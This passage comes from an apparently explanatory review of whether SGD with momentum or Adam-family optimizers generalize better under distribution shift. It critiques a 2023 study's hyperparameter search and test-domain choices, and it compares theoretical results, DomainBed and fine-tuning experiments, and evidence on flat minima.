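Another test used CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other damage. Momentum SGD averaged 42.89% and Adam 42.06%, with standard deviations of nearly seven points, so the test hardly distinguishes between them.

### The choice of test domains

Naganuma and colleagues held out only one domain from each DomainBed dataset, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out every domain in turn and repeated their whole study three times. On VLCS, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training scored 97.6% when the test domain was Caltech101, but between 63.3% and 76.4% on the other three domains. Naganuma and colleagues tested on Caltech101, where all five optimizers reached at least 99.29% in their best runs, so those scores could differ by at most 0.71 percentage points. On PACS they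 tested on art images, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported 88.1% accuracy, and not on cartoons (78.0%) or sketches (79.1%). Momentum SGD's lead might grow or disappear on these harder domains.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that information about the test domain can leak into results like these through oracle selection and through supervised pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both optimizers start from the same pretrained weights, so pretraining does not obviously favour either. But the ResNet-50 results on DomainBed are therefore about fine-tuning, where the optimizer adjusts a network that already recognizes most objects. The Backgrounds Challenge is the study's only large image task in which networks are trained from scratch.

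Naganuma and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly left out newer optimizers and used only a few network architectures. They do not list as limitations the single test domains or their search settings, which may matter more.

### How well the study tuned Adam

Naganuma and colleagues compare their Adam scores with published ones only on the DomainBed datasets. On DomainNet, their score is just 0.08 points higher, even with a much larger search. For the two text datasets, the natural comparison is with the baselines in *WILDS*, and their Adam scores are lower on both.

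| Dataset | Published baseline (%) | Best Adam run in the study (%) | Best non-adaptive run in the study (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 58.4 | 58.48 | 62.24 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.00 | 54.66 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 46.82 | 60.07 |

Adam's best score on CivilComments is about two and a half standard deviations below the *WILDS* baseline, which had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across repeated runs. The rule for choosing models cannot explain the shortfall, because it favored the study's Adam. Its 46.82% is the best of 554 runs on the test data itself, whereas *WILDS* chose settings on a separate validation set with a similar shift. The ten best Nesterov runs average 55.98%, almost exactly the published baseline. On this dataset, the non-adaptive optimizers did about as well as earlier researchers had done with AdamW, and the study's Adam did much worse. The largest lead in the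 study therefore looks more like a failure to tune Adam than a general weakness of adaptive steps.

The search settings may explain this. All five optimizers had the same range of learning rates, from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$. Choi and colleagues warn against sharing ranges, because settings with the same name can need very different values in different optimizers. Choi and colleagues also searched on a logarithmic scale, which gives each power of ten an equal share of the trials. Naganuma and colleagues say they drew their initial settings from a uniform distribution and do not mention a logarithmic scale. Uniform draws rarely land near Adam's usual settings, which are close to the edges of the ranges.

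| Region of Adam's search range | Uniform draws in the region | Logarithmic draws in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate below $10^{-4}$ | 0.9% | 33% |
| $\epsilon$ below $10^{-5}$ | 1.0% | 60% |
| $\beta_2$ above 0.99 | 0.9% | 33% |

People who fine-tune models like DistilBERT with Adam commonly use a learning rate of a few times $10^{-5}$, an $\epsilon$ near its default, and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Fewer than one in a million uniform draws would land near all three values. Momentum SGD has fewer settings to get right, and its usual momentum of 0.9 is much farther from the edge of its range than Adam's $\beta_2$ is.

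Bayesian optimization can make up for a poor starting point, and the histograms of learning rates in the appendix do depart from a uniform distribution. Naganuma and colleagues also checked whether the starting point mattered on PACS. They began one search from the default settings of PyTorch, a standard software library, and another from random settings, and the results were about the same after more than 200 trials. This is reassuring for PACS, but there is no such check for CivilComments or DomainNet, the two datasets where non-adaptive optimizers had the largest leads.

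The shared range may have hurt SGD as well. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the final search range for SGD's learning rate began at $10^{-2}$ for a small CNN on images of clothing and at 1 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Naganuma and colleagues searched only up to $10^{-2}$. On Rotated MNIST, they had to extend training from 5,000 steps to 100,000 because the training loss was not falling far enough, as would be expected if the learning rates were too low. The limit could therefore have caused the non-adaptive family's one clear defeat outside Colored MNIST. It also makes momentum SGD's win on the Backgrounds Challenge more impressive, since Choi and colleagues' range for momentum SGD on ImageNet was $10^{-2}$ to 1.

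For Adam, the Backgrounds Challenge raises the opposite concern. Naganuma and colleagues capped $\epsilon$ at $10^{-3}$, while Choi and colleagues searched from $10^{-2}$ to 100 when they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with Adam. Naganuma and colleagues describe their range as wider than those in practical use, but Choi and colleagues cite earlier work that trained an image network with RMSProp at $\epsilon = 1$. In a separate experiment, Naganuma and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ beyond the cap and found that Adam's OOD accuracy moved towards that of momentum SGD. This is some of their best evidence that adaptive steps cause the deficit, because the optimizer is otherwise the same. It also means that Adam users may be able to recover much of the difference by tuning $\epsilon$ alone.

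### Tuning on one distribution and judging on another

Choi and colleagues' containment argument for Adam applies only to the measure used for tuning. Oracle selection uses OOD accuracy both to choose models and to compare them, so Adam could not lose if $\epsilon$ were unlimited and the search complete. The ten wins under oracle selection are therefore wins over a restricted version of Adam.

When users select models by in-distribution validation accuracy, Adam's additional settings can lower OOD accuracy, even though the best available OOD accuracy is at least as high as with momentum SGD. Suppose momentum SGD's most accurate model scores 96.0% in-distribution and 87% OOD. Adam with a very large $\epsilon$ could match it, but suppose another Adam setting scores 96.5% in-distribution and 83% OOD. A user who sees only the in-distribution scores will choose that setting and lose four points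 on the shifted data.

Whether this happens in practice depends on how well in-distribution accuracy separates good solutions from bad ones among the most accurate models. The closely matched models on PACS suggest that it does so poorly. Removing the cap would therefore not guarantee a result in Adam's favour. The deciding experiment would be to let $\epsilon$ vary without a limit, choose models by validation accuracy and compare them on shifted data. Naganuma and colleagues tried large values of $\epsilon$ only in the small experiment described above and kept the cap in their main search.

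## Theory and later experiments, for and against SGD

Theorists have proved results for and against gradient descent. In one artificial problem, Adam memorizes noise that gradient descent ignores. In another, a simplified Adam finds a useful feature that gradient descent neglects. The results of later experiments also conflict, and several of the largest gaps are in favour of Adam or AdamW.

### A problem where Adam learns noise

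Zou, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization*, analysed artificial images made of two patches. One patch contains the feature, a vector $v$ whose first coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ to match the label and whose other coordinates are zero. The other patch contains random noise $\xi$ in some of the remaining coordinates, plus a faint copy of the feature with the wrong sign. They proved that both Adam and gradient descent (SGD with all the examples in every batch) can train a two-layer convolutional network to zero training error. The network trained with gradient descent classifies almost all new images correctly, while the one trained with Adam does no better than guessing.

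The proof relies on the fact that Adam with small steps behaves much like sign descent, which moves every weight by the learning rate $\eta$ and ignores the size of the gradient. The feature occupies one coordinate, so a hidden unit's response to it grows by at most $\eta$ per step. The noise in an image occupies many coordinates, and the response to it grows by about

$$\eta \sum_k |\xi_k|.$$

In their simulation, the noise has 100 coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their absolute values sum to about 8, so the network learns the noise about eight times as fast as the feature. Under gradient descent, growth depends on squared length, and the theorem assumes that the noise vector is shorter than the feature. Every image in a class also moves the response to the feature in the same direction, whereas only one image contributes to learning each noise vector. The feature therefore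 grows faster, and the network's activation function amplifies the difference.

The network trained with Adam ends up worse than one that had missed the feature. Once its responses to the noise are large, the reversed copy of the feature dominates the gradient for the first coordinate, and the weight there changes sign. New images have different noise, so what the network memorized is useless, and it responds to the real feature with the wrong sign. In the simulation with 200 training images, test error was 88.4% for Adam and zero for gradient descent.

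The theorem assumes noise so sparse that it hardly overlaps between images. Ignoring constants, 200 images would require more than a billion coordinates. The simulation had only 1,000 and showed the same effect, so the condition may be stricter than necessary. Zou and colleagues also proved that the difference disappears in convex problems, such as training a linear classifier, if there is any weight decay. This weakens Wilson and colleagues' linear example as an explanation for what happens in deep networks.

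Naganuma and colleagues cite this theory, but their results differ from its prediction. The theory assumes that test images come from the same distribution as training images, so the large accuracy gap it predicts between optimizers is in-distribution, where they found little difference.

### A problem where gradient descent misses a feature

In one simulation in *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied points in a plane. The negative class forms a cluster around $(-0.375, 0)$, and the positive class forms two, around $(0.225, 0.3)$ and $(0.225, -0.3)$. The first coordinate is enough to classify most points, but the best boundary is bent because a point far above or below the horizontal axis is probably positive even if its first coordinate is slightly negative.

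They proved that gradient descent turns every hidden unit of a two-layer network towards the horizontal axis, so the network uses only the sign of $x_1$. Sign descent turns some units towards the diagonals. In a very wide network, the resulting classifier predicts the positive class when

$$3x_1 + |x_2| > 0,$$

which is closer to the best boundary.

The reason can be seen in a single step for a unit that pushes the output towards the positive class and whose weights point 10 degrees above the horizontal. The two positive clusters contribute to the step in the same horizontal direction but in opposite vertical directions, so their vertical contributions nearly cancel. With the clusters described above and a standard deviation of 0.1, their gradient formula gives a vertical component about 3% as large as the horizontal one. Gradient descent keeps that proportion, so its step is flatter than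 the unit's current direction and turns the unit towards the horizontal axis. Sign descent makes both components the same size, so it moves the unit diagonally.

The proofs assume unlimited data, a linear loss and fixed output weights. They cover Adam without momentum, and Vasudeva and colleagues could analyse Adam with its usual kind of averaging only for clusters with no spread. The benefit was small in their simulations with finite data, at 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of test accuracy. Training on small batches made Adam's boundary less bent. Vasudeva and colleagues also proved that the bent classifier does better on some shifted data, where the clusters are stretched along the second coordinate, but this shift is much milder than the reversal of a spurious correlation.

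The two theories are compatible because both start from the fact that rescaling in adaptive steps gives more influence to directions with small gradients. Those directions contain noise in Zou and colleagues' images and information about the label in Vasudeva and colleagues' clusters. If this carries over to real networks, Adam should help when the spurious feature has the largest gradients and a reliable feature has smaller ones, and do harm when the small gradients come mainly from chance patterns in the training data. Neither theory predicts that one optimizer is always better, and Vasudeva and colleagues explicitly say they do not recommend one for every case.

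### Tests with spurious features

Vasudeva and colleagues tested their prediction on handwritten digits with a small coloured patch in the corner. In training, zeros had a red patch, and ones and twos had a green patch. When the colours were swapped at test time, the network trained with SGD had 66.6% accuracy and the one trained with Adam had 86%. The SGD network's predictions also matched a linear classifier's on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for Adam, which is consistent with SGD having learned a simpler rule.

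This test differs from Colored MNIST in a way that favours Adam. Digit shape predicts the label perfectly in this test, so a network that learns both features has a good alternative to colour. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does during training.

In another artificial dataset, each image combined a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. The digit matched the label 95% of the time and the photograph always did. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% for SGD and 14.2% for Adam, so both networks relied heavily on the digit. After retraining only the last layer on balanced data, accuracy rose to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. Adam's network had therefore learned more about the photographs than its original predictions showed.

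Results on four established benchmarks gave mixed support. Waterbirds pairs birds with land or water backgrounds, and CelebA links hair colour with gender. In MultiNLI, where the task is to classify how two sentences are related, negation words often accompany contradictions. The table gives worst-group accuracy over four runs.

| Dataset | SGD (%) | Adam (%) | Adam's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
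| Waterbirds | 71.95 ± 0.94 | 73.44 ± 2.57 | 1.49 |
| CelebA | 67.64 ± 3.09 | 68.19 ± 2.66 | 0.55 |
| MultiNLI | 54.38 ± 1.59 | 67.21 ± 1.93 | 12.83 |
| CivilComments | 43.72 ± 4.22 | 69.64 ± 2.18 | 25.92 |

The leads are smaller than the spread of the results on the two image datasets but large on the text datasets. The lead on CivilComments contradicts the 2023 study's biggest win for non-adaptive optimizers, though the two experiments differed in several ways.

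| | Naganuma and colleagues | Vasudeva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DistilBERT | BERT, a larger model |
| Search for settings | Hundreds of runs per optimizer | About four combinations per optimizer |
| Choice of model | Best score on the test data | Best worst-group score on validation data |
| Non-adaptive result (%) | 60.07 (Nesterov) | 43.72 (SGD without momentum) |
| Adam result (%) | 46.82 | 69.64 |

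In each experiment, the optimizer that did worse had the weaker hyperparameter search. Vasudeva and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the lowest value in the 2023 study's range. Uniform sampling from that range would almost never produce a value close to it. For SGD they tried only one learning rate, $10^{-3}$. Their SGD model's average accuracy across the groups was also about eleven points lower than their Adam model's, so it seems to have learned the task poorly in general.

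Adam's score differs by nearly 23 points between the two experiments. The larger model may explain some of the difference, but the result strengthens the suspicion that the 2023 study tuned Adam badly on this dataset. It does not show that a well-tuned Adam beats a well-tuned Nesterov momentum, because neither group ran that comparison.

### Fine-tuning newer image models

Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) compared the optimizers more evenly in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*. They fine-tuned seven pretrained models on five datasets with distribution shifts, tried six learning rates for each optimizer and chose models by in-distribution validation accuracy. AdamW averaged 76.0% OOD accuracy and momentum SGD averaged 72.0%. The in-distribution averages were closer, at 91.5% and 90.3%.

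The next table gives each model's average OOD accuracy. CLIP models learn from images paired with text, DINO learns from unlabeled images, and ConvNeXt is a modernized convolutional network. The last column is for SGD with the first layer frozen, meaning that fine-tuning doesn't change that layer's weights.

| Pretrained model | SGD (%) | AdamW (%) | SGD, first layer frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
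| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.8 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 75.8 | 75.6 | 77.0 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 68.2 | 70.7 | 71.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 77.3 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| BiT ResNet-50 | 73.1 | 73.6 | 74.4 |
| BiT ResNet-101 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 75.6 |

Excluding the two CLIP models reduces AdamW's lead from about four points to one. Some individual results are also unstable. SGD scored 72.8% with the smaller CLIP model on DomainNet, with a 90% confidence interval of 18 points either way over three runs. The optimizers were nearly tied on both ResNets, which is closer to the small differences that Naganuma and colleagues found with ResNet-50.

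AdamW can outperform SGD out of distribution even when both fit the training distribution about equally well. On Camelyon17, a dataset of hospital tissue images, the smaller CLIP model reached 99.4% in-distribution accuracy with SGD and 99.5% with AdamW, but its OOD accuracy was 86.8% with SGD and 95.7% with AdamW. In the 2023 study's closely matched comparison on PACS, by contrast, momentum SGD had the higher OOD accuracy.

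Kumar and colleagues traced the problem to the first layer, which turns patches of an image into vectors for the later layers. In the newer models, its gradients at the start of fine-tuning were much larger than those of the other layers. SGD uses the same learning rate for every layer, so a rate high enough for the rest of the network changes the first layer too much, and a rate low enough for the first layer leaves the others undertrained. AdamW rescales the gradients, which makes the size of the steps more even across layers.

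Freezing the first layer tests this explanation directly. That layer holds less than 1% of a Vision Transformer's weights, yet freezing it raised SGD's average OOD accuracy from 72.0% to 76.7%. Removing momentum as well gave 76.9%. Freezing the layer raised AdamW's accuracy only from 76.0% to 76.5%, as one would expect if AdamW's rescaling had already protected the layer.

The large gradients seem to come mainly from how the model was pretrained. When Kumar and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet with each optimizer, the AdamW version had unusually large first-layer gradients and the SGD version did not. Fine-tuning the AdamW version with SGD gave worse OOD accuracy. The best optimizer for fine-tuning may therefore depend on the pretraining optimizer, which the 2023 study did not vary.

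The choice of pretrained model can matter far more than the optimizer. In a later study, *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection...* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025), Mitliagkas and three co-authors fine-tuned 100 pretrained models. They found that larger models and larger pretraining datasets generally improved both OOD accuracy and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

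On Office-Home, the best specialized training method raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.7% to 64.7%, whereas a larger model with ordinary training reached 87.4%. On DomainNet, the larger model beat the best method for ResNet-50 by 18.3 points, while the best non-adaptive optimizer in the 2023 study beat the best adaptive one by 3.8 points. The later study was designed to vary the model's size and architecture, the amount of pretraining data and the pretraining strategy, but not the fine-tuning optimizer.

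### More comparisons on DomainBed

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization*, tested optimizers on five DomainBed datasets and the newer NICO++. They followed DomainBed's usual rules, with 20 trials per search and model selection on the training domains. On the DomainBed datasets they held out each domain in turn, while Mitliagkas and colleagues tested on only one.

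| Dataset | SGD (%) | Adam (%) | AdamW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 79.9 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| VLCS | 78.1 | 77.3 | 77.4 |
| Office-Home | 68.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 |
| Terra Incognita | 44.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| DomainNet | 43.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 |
| NICO++ | 77.2 | 76.9 | 77.5 |
| Average | 65.3 | 65.6 | 66.0 |

SGD beats Adam on five of the six datasets, but by less than one point each time. It trails Adam by 4.3 points on PACS, which puts its average below Adam's. AdamW also beats Adam on five datasets and has the highest average of the three. These results support the narrower claim that Adam is a doubtful default for domain generalization. They give little reason to prefer SGD, because AdamW matches or exceeds it on every dataset except VLCS.

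Zhang and colleagues suggest that SGD is more sensitive to its settings and that 20 trials are too few to tune it, whereas Naganuma and colleagues ran hundreds. Zhang and colleagues also found that training on PACS for 15,000 steps instead of 5,000 raised SGD to 82.6% and narrowed its gap with Adam, which scored 84.0%, to 1.4 points. A user with little compute might reasonably choose AdamW even if SGD could eventually catch up.

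Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, reported a larger deficit for SGD. They introduced GENIE, an optimizer designed to stop a small group of weights from dominating training. The SGD and Adam scores in their main table come from Zhang and colleagues, so they are not independent confirmation. But they also ran new tests in which they trained a network on one domain and tested it on all the others. Adam averaged 51.2% over four datasets and SGD 44.7%. Adam led by 14.8 points on PACS and 10.7 on Terra Incognita, while SGD led by 4.2 on VLCS.

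Poor tuning may explain much of this gap. In Cho and colleagues' runs with several training domains, SGD scored 51.3% on Office-Home after 5,000 steps and 63.9% after 15,000. Zhang and colleagues had reached 68.5% in 5,000 steps. SGD was apparently still far from converging in the shorter runs, and the single-domain tests may have had the same problem.

### Flat minima as an explanation

A popular explanation for SGD's supposed advantage is that it finds flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. A shift in the data changes the loss surface slightly, so a network at a flat minimum should lose less accuracy than one at a sharp minimum. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still gives this as the reason that SGD often generalizes better than Adam.

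Zhang, Xu and colleagues began from the same idea, but their measurements do not fit it well. SGD, Adam and AdamW all ended at sharp minima on PACS. Only optimizers designed to find flat minima, such as SAM and their own method, FAD, reached much flatter ones. FAD also had the best average accuracy, at 67.6%, so optimizing for flatness may help, but that would not explain a difference between ordinary SGD and Adam.

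Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested the link between flatness and accuracy more broadly. They used measures of sharpness that adjust for the size of each weight, because simpler measures have a known flaw. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the measured sharpness without changing any prediction.

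Among 72 CLIP models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings, the flatter ones did worse on three shifted test sets. A likely reason is that higher learning rates tended to produce flatter solutions but also changed more of what CLIP had learned from its much larger pretraining dataset. Fifty BERT models that differed only in their random seeds had almost the same in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracy on shifted data, and sharpness had almost no correlation with either.

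Andriushchenko and colleagues did not compare SGD with Adam, so flatness may still matter for that choice in some settings. But their results rule out the general assumption that a flatter solution will be more accurate under distribution shift. An optimizer's tendency to find flat minima is therefore weak evidence that it will do better on unfamiliar data.
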